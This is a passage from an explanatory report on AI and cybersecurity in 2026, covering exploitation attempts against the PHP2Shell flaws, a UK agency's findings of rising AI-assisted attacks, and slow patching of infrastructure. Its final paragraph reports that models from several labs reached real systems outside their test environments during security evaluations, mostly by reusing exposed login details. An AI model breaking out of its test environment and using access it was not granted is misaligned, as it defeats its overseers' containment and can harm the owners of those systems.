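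*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 22 October there had been millions of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in. A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation. The episode shows that AI can also help defenders find flaws, and that a flaw in widely used software does not automatically lead to disaster. This is only one case, however, and disaster was avoided partly because these flaws were unexpectedly hard to exploit.

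On 22 September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and there had been no comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using cheap published models to exploit familiar weaknesses. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals but very likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. On this evidence, AI is making it easier for people who already want to attack to do so, even if it is not making more people want to attack.

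It is unclear whether defenders will eventually catch up. Faster fixing fits the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, which favours defenders, but only if people install the fixes. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can go unpatched for years, often because their operators cannot shut them down.

Some of the recent incidents were cases of mishandling, like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, rather than deliberate attacks. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their test environments during security evaluations, mostly through simple methods such as reusing exposed login details. Threats of retaliation would not have prevented this.
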